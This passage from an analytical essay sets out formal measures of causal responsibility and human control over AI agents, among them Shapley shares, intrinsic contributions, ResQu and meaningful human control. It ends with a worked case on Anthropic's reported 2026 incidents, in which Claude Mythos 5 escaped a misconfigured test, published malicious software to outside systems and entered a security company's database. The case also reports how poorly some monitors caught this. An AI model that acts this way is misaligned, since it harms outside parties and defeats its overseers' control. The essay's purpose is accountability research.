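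Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using the split to adjust blame. A clinician should know how drugs affect a patient but may be unable to predict how an unfamiliar AI will respond. On that basis, the clinician would bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the recommendation, and the AI's 26.5% would not be counted.

That 26.5% comes from helpful recommendations that the AI would have made after an override that never happened. Excusing the clinician for this part of the effect therefore doesn't make the AI responsible for that share of the failed treatment. The AI's mistake was recommending the treatment at step 10, and judging that requires a separate calculation with the recommendation as the action under study.

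The split also depends on the order of the comparison. Suppose a patient would have recovered only if both the treatment at step 10 and the later treatments had been different. Restoring the original step-10 treatment prevents the recovery, so Yₘ = 0 and the formula assigns the whole effect to the patient's condition. An analyst could instead keep the new step-10 treatment and restore the original later treatments. That would also prevent the recovery, but the whole effect would then be attributed to later choices. Anyone who reports the 45.6% should therefore say which comparison produced it.

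### When one agent gives orders to another

Triantafyllou and colleagues also ran an experiment that resembles an operator directing an AI agent. A large language model, the planner, told two simulated actors which objects to pick up in a grid and where to deliver them. In the original run, it sent both actors for pink objects. The researchers then forced one actor to disobey and pick up a green object. The planner responded by sending that actor to the green delivery point.

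The disobedient actor was credited with all of the effect through later choices, and the planner with none. The planner changed its orders, but it could affect the deliveries only through the actors. The other actor also got 0, because it would have behaved the same way whatever the disobedient actor picked up.

In a second version, the researchers left the actor obedient and made the planner order the green object from the start. The total effect was the same as before, but all of it now ran through the actor's later choices. The planner's orders don't move anything by themselves, so they had no direct effect through the environment.

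These results accurately describe who directly produced the effect, but they are a bad guide to who decided on it. If a manager sends new orders to a payment agent during a run and the agent follows them exactly, the same method would assign all the influence to the agent and none to those orders.

### Counting only what each component adds

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, propose a measure that credits a component only with the variation it adds, not the variation it inherits from earlier components. PyWhy's *Quantifying Intrinsic Causal Influence*, the documentation for software that computes the measure, illustrates it with three trains, where train C waits for train B, which waits for train A.

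Suppose A's own delays have a standard deviation of ten minutes, and B and C each add independent delays with a standard deviation of two minutes. The variance of C's arrival time is 100 + 4 + 4 = 108, so A contributes 93% of it and B only 4%. Yet if someone held B back for ten minutes, C would be ten minutes late. B therefore has a large total effect on C but a small intrinsic contribution.

To compute an intrinsic contribution, the analyst writes each component as a function of its inputs and a random factor of its own. Substituting these functions into one another leaves an outcome that depends only on the random factors. The analyst then reveals the factors one at a time, in causal order, and records how much each reduces the uncertainty about the outcome. If H is a measure of uncertainty and U_j is component j's random factor, its contribution to the outcome Y is

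H(Y | U₁, …, U_{j−1}) − H(Y | U₁, …, U_j).

A common choice for H is entropy, measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of 0.

Now let the operator pick one of the two prompts at random, each with probability 1/2. If the agent always obeys, learning the prompt removes all uncertainty about whether it pays. The operator contributes 1 bit and the agent 0. If the agent does the opposite of its prompt in 10% of runs, some uncertainty remains after the prompt is known:

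−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47.

The agent therefore contributes 0.47 bits and the operator the other 0.53. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of disobedience and shows the agent's share when variance replaces entropy.

| How often the agent does the opposite | Operator (entropy) | Agent (entropy) | Agent (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% of runs | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
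| 10% of runs | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 50% of runs | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row fits the idea that an obedient agent merely passes on the operator's influence. The last row is a problem because an agent that reliably does the opposite of what its operator wants is as predictable as an obedient one, so it also gets 0.

Janzing and colleagues give the measure a causal meaning through "structure-preserving" interventions, which randomise the agent's action while keeping its usual dependence on the prompt. Forcing the agent to pay would remove that dependence. Rerunning the agent many times on the same prompt is a structure-preserving intervention, so an analyst can estimate the agent's contribution without knowing how it works internally.

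They also use the Shapley value to average over the orders in which the random factors can be revealed, and this changes the answer. If the agent's random factor is revealed first, learning that the agent will disobey doesn't help predict whether it will pay, because the prompt is still unknown. The agent gets 0 in that order and 0.47 in the other, for an average of 0.23. But the same behaviour could come from an agent that pays regardless of its prompt in 10% of runs, refuses regardless in another 10%, and obeys in the rest. The average would then be 0.33. In causal order, where the prompt comes first, the agent gets 0.47 under both explanations. Triantafyllou and colleagues use the causal order for decisions made over time, which seems right for prompts and actions too.

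They apply this version to the 54.4% of the sepsis effect that ran through the patient's condition, and attribute almost all of it to step 13. Knowing what the patient's condition would have been at that step would remove nearly all the uncertainty about this part of the effect. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) extends intrinsic contributions to the input features of neural networks.

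### Errors earn a share and reliable skill earns none

An AI system's intrinsic contribution can be a misleading measure of its importance. Suppose one invoice in ten is fake, and we compare three agents by their contribution to whether an invoice gets paid.

| Agent | Contribution of the invoices | Contribution of the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects every fake and pays every genuine invoice | 0.47 bits | 0 |
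| Pays everything | 0 | 0 |
| Rejects one invoice in ten at random | 0 | 0.47 bits |

The agent that prevents all the fraud and the agent that prevents none both score zero, and only the agent that guesses scores higher. A developer could reduce an agent's measured contribution by removing the randomness from its answers, even if the agent then paid every fraudster.

Operators can lower their measured contribution even more easily by varying their prompts less. The operator in the earlier example got 0.53 bits only because they chose between the prompts at random. If they use the reckless prompt in only one run out of a hundred, and the agent still disobeys in 10% of runs, the agent's share of the total rises from 47% to 95%. If they always use the reckless prompt, the agent's share is 100%, because the prompt no longer varies. Most system prompts stay the same over thousands of runs, so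 an analyst who measures only the variation in the logs will find that the operators contributed almost nothing.

The analyst can correct for this by including prompts that the operator could reasonably have written but didn't. The result then depends on which prompts the analyst includes and how likely each one is. Choosing default actions raises the same problem, and it is better to choose the alternatives openly than to rely only on the prompts that appear in the logs.

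### Tracing a behaviour to its origin

Sometimes an investigator wants to know where a particular behaviour came from. The payment agent may have trusted the fraudster's account because of its system prompt, because of text in the invoice, or because it had wrongly concluded earlier in the run that the account was safe. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose answering such questions by restoring the agent to a saved point, changing only the history it sees, and letting it continue. They distinguish four kinds of change:

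- repairing an earlier error;
- attributing the same words to a different source;
- replacing the history with neutral or idealised text of the same length;
- inserting an error that did not occur.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite experiments by Chen and colleagues, who took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented the same text as coming from a user, a tool or a memory. The rate at which models explicitly corrected the claims rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. An agent may therefore go along with a false statement partly because the statement appears to be its own.

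Earlier actions also leave traces outside the conversation. The coding benchmark ChainSWE gives agents a series of bugs to fix. Agents fixed 58.9% when each task started from a correct version of the code, but 36.5% when they continued from the code left by earlier tasks. The ChainSWE paper attributes 48% of the later failures to this inherited code.

An edited history must match the state of the world. If an investigator deletes the record of a mistaken payment but leaves the account empty, the agent faces a situation that could never have arisen. Deleting only the record shows the effect of what the agent reads, in a world the mistake has already changed. To measure the whole effect of the mistake, the investigator must go back to before the payment, or change the history and the account balance together.

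### Choosing a measure for the question

A design review looks for changes that would make future losses less likely. Agent-specific effects help find reviewers whose decisions make no difference, and intrinsic contributions help find the component that adds the most unpredictability. Neither is enough alone, because a predictable component can consistently make bad decisions. For example, a review that looked only at variation would not flag an agent that pays every fraudster.

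If an investigator is tracing a behaviour to its origin, a low intrinsic contribution from the agent is a reason to look further back in the chain. The investigator can then vary the prompt, the invoice or the earlier history and see which change alters the behaviour.

Accountability depends on what happened in the particular run. Suppose again that the agent does the opposite of its prompt in 10% of runs, so it pays the fraudster in 90% of runs under the reckless prompt and in 10% under the safe one. If the loss happened under the reckless prompt, the chance that the safe prompt would have prevented it is at least 80/90, or 89%. The prompt was therefore very probably a but-for cause, and the operator should bear most of the responsibility if they could have foreseen the danger. If the loss happened under the safe prompt, the operator had forbidden the payment and the agent made it anyway.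 The agent's intrinsic contribution is 47% in both cases, because the measure averages over runs in which the agent obeyed and runs in which it did not.

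## Measuring control over many decisions instead of one outcome

Averaging over many runs is suited to measuring who controls a company's payments, but not to determining who lost its money on one afternoon. Control is the ability to settle the outcome either way in whatever circumstances arise, whereas responsibility for one loss depends on what each party did and partly on luck. A party can therefore be fully responsible for a loss it had little power to prevent, or have great control over payments and never cause a loss. Retrospective measures cover a single outcome that has happened, while prospective measures cover the range of possible outcomes.

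### A stop switch that works one time in ten

Suppose an AI agent starts sending money to a fraudster while an operator holds a stop switch that works one time in ten. The operator doesn't press it, and the company loses the money. An engineer later finds that the switch would have worked this time. Let A = 1 if the agent sends the money and N = 1 if the operator does not press the switch. The equation for the loss is O = A ∧ N, so both parties are but-for causes, each has a degree of responsibility of 1, and each is assigned half of the loss.

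The scores change if one measures how much each party raised the probability of a loss, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. Sending the money raised that probability from 0 to 1, while not pressing the switch raised it from 0.9 to 1.

| Measure | AI agent | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility when the switch would have worked | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility when it would have failed | 1 | 0 |
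| Average degree over many such events | 1 | 0.1 |
| Increase in the probability of a loss | 1 | 0.1 |
| Shapley share of the probability of a loss | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The first row is correct for this event, but the lower rows describe how much power the operator had. Neither answer excuses the operator, because pressing the switch had no downside and an operator who believed that it always worked had good reason to press it. The 0.1 also does not account for whoever let the switch become so unreliable. Repairing the switch alone would not have saved the money, because the operator never pressed it, but repairing and pressing it would have lowered the chance of a loss from 1 to 0.

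### The ResQu model

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a prospective measure of responsibility for people who make decisions with an automated system. They consider the 1/(k + 1) formula unsuitable for designing such systems because it applies only when the actions and outcome are known. A designer needs to know the average contribution a person will make across future cases, many of which involve chance.

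Their model follows information through four stages: gathering it, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. The human's share is

H(Z|Y) / H(Z),

where Z is the action finally taken, Y is everything the automation contributed, and H is entropy. The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once one knows the automation's output. The model has no other source of noise, so this remaining uncertainty must come from the human. The share is 0 if the automation's output fully determines the action and 1 if the action is independent of it. In effect, this is the human's intrinsic contribution with the AI's output revealed first, expressed as a fraction of the total.

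Suppose the AI agent recommends approving half of all payments and rejecting the other half, and a reviewer makes the final decision. The reviewer departs from the recommendation 5% of the time, equally often in both directions. Half of the final decisions are approvals, so H(Z) = 1 bit, and

H(Z|Y) = −0.05 log₂ 0.05 − 0.95 log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.29.

| How often the reviewer departs from the AI | Reviewer's share |
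|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of payments | 0.08 |
| 5% of payments | 0.29 |
| 10% of payments | 0.47 |
| 50% of payments | 1 |

The reviewer's share is 0.29 even though the reviewer changed only 5% of the decisions, because entropy measures how hard the decisions are to predict, and a few unpredictable exceptions add a lot of uncertainty. The share also depends on the mix of payments. If the reviewer overturns 1% of the agent's recommendations at random, the share is 0.08 when the agent recommends approving half of the payments and 0.42 when it recommends approving 98%. Two reviewers' shares are therefore comparable only if the reviewers handle similar payments.

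### A weapon with a human in the loop

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a simplified weapon that finds objects, classifies each as a target or not, and leaves the final decision to an operator. The weapon and the operator see different features of each object, and neither can always recognise a target. The sensitivity of each is the distance, in standard deviations, between the average target and the average non-target. Douer and Meyer assumed that the operator was perfectly rational, knew how accurate the weapon was, and weighed mistakes as the weapon's designers did. In their main example, one object in five was a target.

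| Weapon's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's share |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Close to 100% |
| Equal, both low | 60% to 80% |
| Equal, both high | 40% to 60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0% |

The operator could override the weapon in every row. Douer and Meyer conclude that requiring a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human will affect what happens. The share is also the same whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless the operator stops it, because the information flows in the same way. This result depends on the model leaving out time. In practice, if the operator is distracted for ten seconds, a weapon that waits for approval will not attack during that time, while one that fires by default can.

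The operator's share of responsibility can rise when the designers' priorities differ from the operator's. With a weapon three times as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share is below 10% if the two use similar thresholds for calling something a target. It rises to between 40% and 50% if their thresholds differ more than tenfold, because a rational operator relies less on a system that weighs mistakes differently.

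These figures measure how much a rational operator would contribute, not how much the operator could. An operator with a 2% share can still refuse every attack. The low share means that refusing would usually be a mistake, given what the operator knows.

### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

People do not always use automation rationally. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students doing a simulated factory inspection. The students judged from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective, while a red or green light showed a classifier's output. The rectangles were easy to tell apart for half of the students and harder for the other half. Each student worked with two classifiers, one right 87% of the time and the other 69%. The researchers calculated shares from the students'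 choices and asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7.

| Student's accuracy | Classifier's accuracy | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions put the four conditions in the right order, and the students' ratings followed the same order. The largest error was in the second row, where weaker students took almost four times the predicted share because they overestimated their own judgement. Their combined sensitivity with the classifier was 2.0, while the classifier alone reached 2.3, so they would have done better by copying the classifier. Their extra share came from making the decisions worse.

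*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli dairy. When an alert reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator presses a button that flushes it with detergent. About once a month, a faulty sensor reports a full tank as empty, but 99.975% of the alerts are true. Even if the operator suspects that the tank still contains milk, the chance that it is empty is 99.775%. An unnecessary inspection costs 750 shekels and wrongly flushing a tank costs 5,040, so the best policy is always to trust the alert, and an operator who does so has a responsibility share of 0.

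The researchers then described a case in which an operator trusted a false alert and ruined about 2,000 litres of milk. A control-room operator assigned the person in the story little responsibility, the shift supervisor assigned full responsibility, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker assigned high responsibility. These responses show little about how managers generally judge such cases, because there was only one person in each role. Pressing the button was a but-for cause of the loss, so the operator in the story had a degree of responsibility of 1 for the ruined milk, which is consistent with a prospective share of 0. The supervisor objected that the operator could have called to check, an option that the ResQu calculation did not include.

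### Decisions that unfold over time

The ResQu formula requires stable behaviour. Suppose the reviewer departs from the AI on 10% of payments in the morning and, when tired, on 1% in the afternoon. The reviewer's share is 0.47 in the morning and 0.08 in the afternoon. Pooling an equal number of payments from each period gives 0.31, which is too low for the morning and too high for the afternoon.

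*Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events* (Saad and Meyer, 2023) extends the approach to decisions whose conditions change as they unfold. It replaces entropy with a measure of causation strength and applies that measure to a choice between two categories. Automation had to be highly sensitive to influence people much, and even then it was unlikely to influence those who were good at the task themselves. The human's causal responsibility could therefore change sharply if fatigue or something else weakened their ability, which Saad and Meyer call a "Responsibility Cliff". A company that tests its reviewers only when they are rested could overestimate how much they contribute at the end of a shift.

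### When the score and control come apart

A reviewer who ignores the AI and tosses a coin for each payment has a share of 1, because the AI's recommendation does not help predict the decision. The share is 0 for a reviewer who checks every invoice independently and reaches the same correct answers as the AI. The table shows four reviewers working with an AI that is right about every payment in a batch where half the payments are fraudulent.

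| What the reviewer does | Share | Wrong decisions | If the AI recommended paying a fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the AI | 0 | None | Pays |
| Checks every invoice and is always right | 0 | None | Refuses |
| Tosses a coin | 1 | Half | Pays half the time |
| Does the opposite of what the AI recommends | 0 | All | Refuses |

The score measures how independent the decisions are of the AI's output, not whether the reviewer could steer them towards a goal. The first two reviewers leave identical records, but only the second could stop a fraud that the AI missed.

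A company can tell these two reviewers apart by planting errors. If it reverses the AI's recommendation on a random 10% of test payments, the careful reviewer's share rises from 0 to 0.47, while the copier's stays at 0. The careful reviewer's share rises because the test creates cases in which their existing ability affects the decision.

A human share of 0 does not necessarily mean that the AI's share is 1, because Douer and Meyer measure the human's unique contribution. If we start instead with the careful reviewer's judgement and measure how much uncertainty the AI adds, the result is also 0. Either the reviewer or the AI would have been enough alone, as in overdetermination. The ResQu formula assigns everything they have in common to the AI because the AI's output comes first in the calculation.

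The formula also cannot score a single past event, because one decision is not enough to estimate probabilities. Douer and Meyer (2023) propose two other measures for this in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*. One compares the belief the person should have formed from all the evidence with the beliefs they would have formed from the AI's information alone and from their own information alone. The person's score is 0 if the combined belief matches the one based on the AI's information and 1 if it matches the one based on their own. If both sources support the same conclusion equally strongly, the score is 0.5, which is fairer than the table's 0 to a careful reviewer who agrees with the AI.

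The second measure scores how reasonable the chosen action was as

e^(U(chosen) − U(best)),

where U is the expected benefit of an action given the available information. The best action scores 1, and worse actions score less. But the result depends on the units. If approving a payment was £20 worse than phoning the supplier, the approval scores 0.82 when the analyst measures benefits in hundreds of pounds and about 0.000000002 in pounds. The analyst would have to fix the scale in advance, perhaps from how people usually choose in such situations.

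### What a group can guarantee

Alongside their measures for a past play, Baier and colleagues use game theory to define forward responsibility, which measures ability directly. A group is forward responsible for an outcome if its members have a joint strategy that prevents the outcome whatever everyone else does, and no smaller part of the group has one. In the basic payment model, the engineer, the agent and the reviewer are each forward responsible for the loss because each can prevent it alone. If either of two reviewers can approve a payment, the reviewers can prevent the loss only by acting together, so they are forward responsible as a pair but not individually.

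Assuming that nobody forgets their own earlier moves, Baier, Funke and Majumdar prove a link between the two kinds of responsibility. A group can guarantee avoiding an outcome exactly when, for every play that ends in it, the group or some part of it was strategically responsible. To establish that a reviewer has control over fraud, one therefore has to consider every way a fraud could get through, not just show that the reviewer could have stopped one.

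The definition is stricter than most people's idea of control. The operator with the unreliable stop switch would not be forward responsible even if the switch worked 99 times in 100. Forward responsibility also depends on which outcome is chosen. A reviewer who can't recognise fakes still controls whether money leaves the account, and can guarantee that no fraudster gets paid by rejecting every payment. But the reviewer can't also guarantee that genuine suppliers get their money. If an engineer can switch on a perfectly reliable account check, the two of them can together guarantee both outcomes.

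Karimian, Khan and Lespérance try to join the two approaches in *Causal, Strategic, and Combined Responsibility Attribution in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*, which defines causal responsibility, strategic responsibility and a combination of them within one type of game.

### Voting power

Measures of voting power use probabilities instead of guarantees. Suppose a payment needs two of three approvals, one from an AI agent and two from human reviewers. Under the Banzhaf index, also called the Penrose-Banzhaf measure, each has a power of 1/2, because each one's vote decides the outcome in half of the possible combinations of the other two votes. This is a priori power, which depends only on the rules. A posteriori power weights each combination by how likely it is in practice.

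*A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates* (Abizadeh and Vetta, 2021) objects that the index leaves out contributions to overdetermined results. In a 3–0 vote, no one voter could have changed the result, so nobody gets any credit. The paper's alternative measure also considers what would happen if one voter on the winning side had switched. A 3–0 vote can become 2–1 in three ways, and each voter is decisive in two of them, so each gets 2/3 for the unanimous vote. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) describes this measure as a voter's expected efficacy, rather than the probability of being decisive.

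Now suppose that each reviewer independently copies the AI's vote 95% of the time and votes the other way in the rest.

| Measure | AI agent | Each reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Banzhaf index, from the rules alone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Probability of being decisive in practice | 0.095 | 0.05 |
| Recursive measure, using the same probabilities | 0.70 | 0.65 |

None of these rows shows how dominant the AI is. The result matches its vote in 99.75% of cases, because it is overruled only when both reviewers vote against it. The measures test each vote while holding the others fixed, so they miss the AI's influence on how the reviewers vote. The ResQu formula includes this influence and gives the two reviewers a combined share of only 0.03 if the AI's votes are evenly balanced.

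### Control that responds to human reasons

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the term "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on British weapons, according to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025). The term still has no agreed definition. Liu and Xu's definition combines understanding the system, being able to intervene, and being able to trace responsibility to people.

The best-known philosophical account is by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that being in the loop is not enough, and neither is having a large causal effect. Someone acting under a powerful drug causes their own movements, but not in a way that responds to reasons. Their account has two necessary conditions:

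- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. If the reasons or facts changed, its behaviour would change accordingly.
- **Tracing.** It is possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation.

They illustrate tracking with a classifier that correctly separated photographs of wolves and huskies, but by looking for snow in the background. A payment agent could fail in the same way if it rejected fraudulent invoices because of their font, and its record would be perfect until a fraudster changed the font.

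On this account, the coin-tossing reviewer does not control the payments, despite having a ResQu share of 1. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that people who knowingly settle an important matter by tossing a coin must still answer for the outcome. The reviewer is therefore accountable for bad payments, even though their decisions don't direct payments towards any goal. The careful reviewer has a share of 0 but responds to the relevant reasons and facts.

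The reviewer who copies the AI is a harder case. The reasons that a system tracks may be those of its designers or of lawmakers rather than its operator's. If the agent reliably follows the company's payment policy, and someone who understands it can answer for it, the company may have meaningful control even though the reviewer adds nothing. *What Makes Creation Human?* (2026), which concerns authorship, likewise accepts that high automation can coexist with high human control. Douer and Meyer assume that meaningful control requires the human to have some causal responsibility. That assumption is reasonable for humanity as a whole, but it does not imply that the final reviewer must have that responsibility.

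Measuring meaningful control with a single number is difficult because its components have to be weighted. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) scores a state's control over a weapon by whether it can understand the system (weight 0.25), predict it (0.25), override it (0.30), intervene in time (0.10) and audit it (0.10). A state with zero for overriding and full marks for everything else would have a weighted total of 0.70, even though nobody could stop the weapon. The weights are illustrative, and the paper found no published expert survey that would justify a particular set.

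### Defining control and its loss

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on loss of control rarely define what people would be losing. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Success by random chance does not count, which rules out the coin-tossing reviewer again. Their definition has four requirements:

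- The party can set goals and change them.
- It has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever disturbances arise.
- The parts of the system it relies on have sufficiently compatible goals.

Control then always depends on whose control is being measured and at what level. A company whose agent pays the right suppliers is in control of its payments, even if the reviewer controls very little. Chin and colleagues also note that people can lose control without an AI gaining it. If an agent floods the reviewers with more proposals than anyone can check, the company can no longer reliably pay the right people, though the agent may not be achieving any goal of its own. This is a strong reason not to divide control into shares that add up to one, as one might divide a loss. Both sides can lose control at once, and better tools can increase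 the control of both.

Definitions of loss of control also differ over whose control matters. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, take the developer's point of view. On their definition, control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system. Prediction alone would not be enough, since an agent that pays every fraudster is perfectly predictable. They also describe a classification that ranks cases by how much harm they do and how hard they are to reverse:

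| Degree | Severity | Persistence |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Low | Low |
| Bounded loss of control | High | Low |
| Strict loss of control | High | High |

Entropy measures ignore whether a decision can be reversed or control regained, though both matter when judging control. A reviewer's share of control is the same whether the company can cancel a payment the next day or never recover it. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted in *Signals in the Noise* (2026), defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". A company whose reviewers add nothing to the agent's decisions still has higher-level control if it can replace the agent tomorrow.

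*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) distinguishes active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, from passive loss, in which people stop overseeing it. It also describes "control inversion", in which the AI comes to control the people who were supposed to control it. Prospective measures are most useful for detecting passive loss, which can happen gradually. If a reviewer's share falls from 0.47 to 0.08 over a year, the company should find out why. The reviewer may have stopped checking, or the agent may have improved so much that a careful reviewer rarely disagrees with it. The company can test which explanation is right by planting errors and seeing whether the reviewer catches them.

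### Do these measures show who holds power?

The best argument for treating prospective measures as estimates of power is that they show when formal authority has no effect. A company can truthfully say that a human approves every payment even if the reviewer's decisions add nothing to the agent's. No retrospective measure would show this from one loss, because the approval was necessary for that payment. Prospective measures also let a company compare designs before anything goes wrong. For example, giving the reviewer an independent source of information should raise their share, and the laboratory results suggest that the model predicts the direction of such changes reasonably well.

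One objection to this measure is that power includes abilities nobody has used. A manager who could shut down the agent but never needs to contributes no variation to the payments. Entropy also doesn't reflect the stakes of each decision. In the balanced task, a reviewer who overturns one recommendation in a thousand has a share of 0.01, whether that decision saves £10 or prevents the company from failing.

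The objections are strong enough that a ResQu share should not be used alone to estimate control. A low share is good evidence that the reviewer is not currently changing many decisions, but only a test can show whether they could. Such a test might add a fraudulent £100,000 invoice to the day's batch, with a recommendation to approve it, and record whether the reviewer notices, whether the reject button works, and whether the payment stops.

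## A worked incident: Claude models that entered real systems during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models entered real organisations' systems during security tests. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* covered the July disclosure of the first three. In each test, a model had to find a piece of information hidden on a fictional company's computers. The prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments.

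In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 as the most worrying. The model published malicious software on a public repository, 15 outside systems ran it, and the model then entered a security company's database. The incident also suits a worked calculation because Anthropic reran the model from several points in the log with altered evidence.

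### A causal model of the incident

The model needs a variable for the harm, one for each of four decisions or omissions, and one background fact that nobody observed.

- C = 1 if the test environment is connected to the internet by mistake.
- I = 1 if the prompt states that the setting is a simulation without internet access.
- A = 1 if Mythos 5 is willing to go ahead when it has been told this, despite signs that the systems are real.
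- M = 1 if no monitor stops the run.
- W = 1 if Mythos 5 would have gone ahead even without the statement in the prompt.
- O = 1 if outside systems run the software.

The equation for the harm is

O = C ∧ A ∧ M ∧ (I ∨ W).

The first four variables all had the value 1. W belongs to the context. The harm depended on the false statement if W = 0 but not if W = 1.

| Part of the equation | Evidence | Status |
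|---|---|---|
| The harm required C | Software published inside a sealed environment could not have reached anyone | Supported |
| The harm required A | Only Mythos 5 published the software | Supported |
| The harm required M | Blocking monitors that Anthropic built afterwards reliably catch this behaviour | Supported if such a monitor is the default |
| The harm required I | No published test removed the statement and reran the model | Assumed |

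The third row depends on which monitor one imagines in place of none. Anthropic tried several on the log of the Mythos 5 run.

| Monitor | Result |
|---|---|
| Blocking monitor built after the incidents | Catches the behaviour reliably |
| Security classifiers used on released models | Block the run, but react to the test's own instructions |
| Classifier that checks an agent's actions in Anthropic's coding product | Denies 66% of actions |
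| Offline monitor that reads the model's reasoning | Flags about 1% of actions |
| The same offline monitor without the reasoning | Flags about 50% of actions |

The classifiers on released models are a poor default because they would have prevented the test. The offline monitor missed the incident because Mythos 5's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. If that monitor is the default, M makes no difference and can be removed from the equation.

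### Would the model have stopped without the statement?

The evidence about W is mixed. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with and without added signs that the systems were real. The signs raised the share of reruns in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. Yet it acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns either way, which suggests that suspecting the target was real did little to restrain it.

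A single line stating that the host was on the public internet had a much larger effect. With that line, Mythos 5 never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do so. Early in the original run, it had written that publishing to the real repository would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that the repository was simulated.

Neither experiment settles the value of W, because both left the false statement in the prompt. A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closer. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, the institute deliberately gave agents internet access and did not tell them to avoid using it against outsiders. Agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Nine of those were among the 43 runs involving Mythos 5 (21%), and the other involved an OpenAI model. iTnews' *Anthropic's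 Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that in one of those nine runs, the agent reasoned that the software site GitHub was probably real. It apparently still treated the site's developers as part of the exercise.

AISI's result shows that Mythos 5 can behave this way without a false statement about internet access. It doesn't show that the model would have done so in Anthropic's test, which set a different challenge. The 21% also covers a range of actions, some much less serious than publishing malicious software. The figure can serve only as a rough estimate of the chance that W = 1.

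The answer also depends on what the prompt would have said instead. It could have left the internet unmentioned, stated truthfully that a connection existed, or forbidden the model to use one. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company now asks testers to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as claims about the environment. A misconfigured network could make a claim of no internet access false, but the instruction would still apply.

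In July Anthropic thought that a prompt listing which systems were off limits would probably have kept its models off the internet. Its later experiments make this doubtful for Mythos 5. A reminder of the limits stopped the model in 90% of reruns when it was the last thing the model had read, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier. Mythos 5 committed to its plan more than 60 actions after reading the opening prompt.

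### Causes, degrees and shares

The table shows the results for three versions of the model. In the middle version, Mythos 5 would have had a 21% chance of going ahead without the false statement in its prompt. Each party's default is the safe alternative: a closed connection, a prompt without the false statement, a model that stops, and a monitor that blocks the run.

| | Statement made no difference (W = 1) | 21% chance that W = 1 | Harm depended on the statement (W = 0) |
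|---|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | C, A, M | C, A, M, and probably I | C, A, M, I |
| Degree of responsibility of C, A and M | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Degree of responsibility of I | 0 | 0.79 on average | 1 |
| Shapley share of C | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25% |
| Shapley share of M | 33.3% | 26.7% | 25% |
| Shapley share of I | 0 | 19.8% | 25% |
| **Shapley share of A, the AI system** | **33.3%** | **26.7%** | **25%** |

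If q is the chance that W = 1, the group {C, A, M} has the value q and all four together have the value 1. Every other group has the value 0, apart from the full one. Mythos 5 therefore contributes q when it joins after C and M alone, which happens in 2 of the 24 orders, and 1 when it joins last, which happens in 6. Its share is

q/12 + 1/4.

The biggest gap in the evidence therefore changes the AI system's share by only about 8 percentage points. Other choices matter more.

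| Choice | AI's share if the statement made no difference | AI's share if the harm depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| As in the previous table | 33% | 25% |
| Default for Mythos 5 is an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7 | 26% | 20% |
| Default for Mythos 5 is another run of Mythos 5 | 6% | 5% |
| Default monitor would have missed the incident | 50% | 33% |
| One more decision by Anthropic was also necessary | 25% | 20% |
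| Parties are Mythos 5, Anthropic and Irregular | 33% | 33% |
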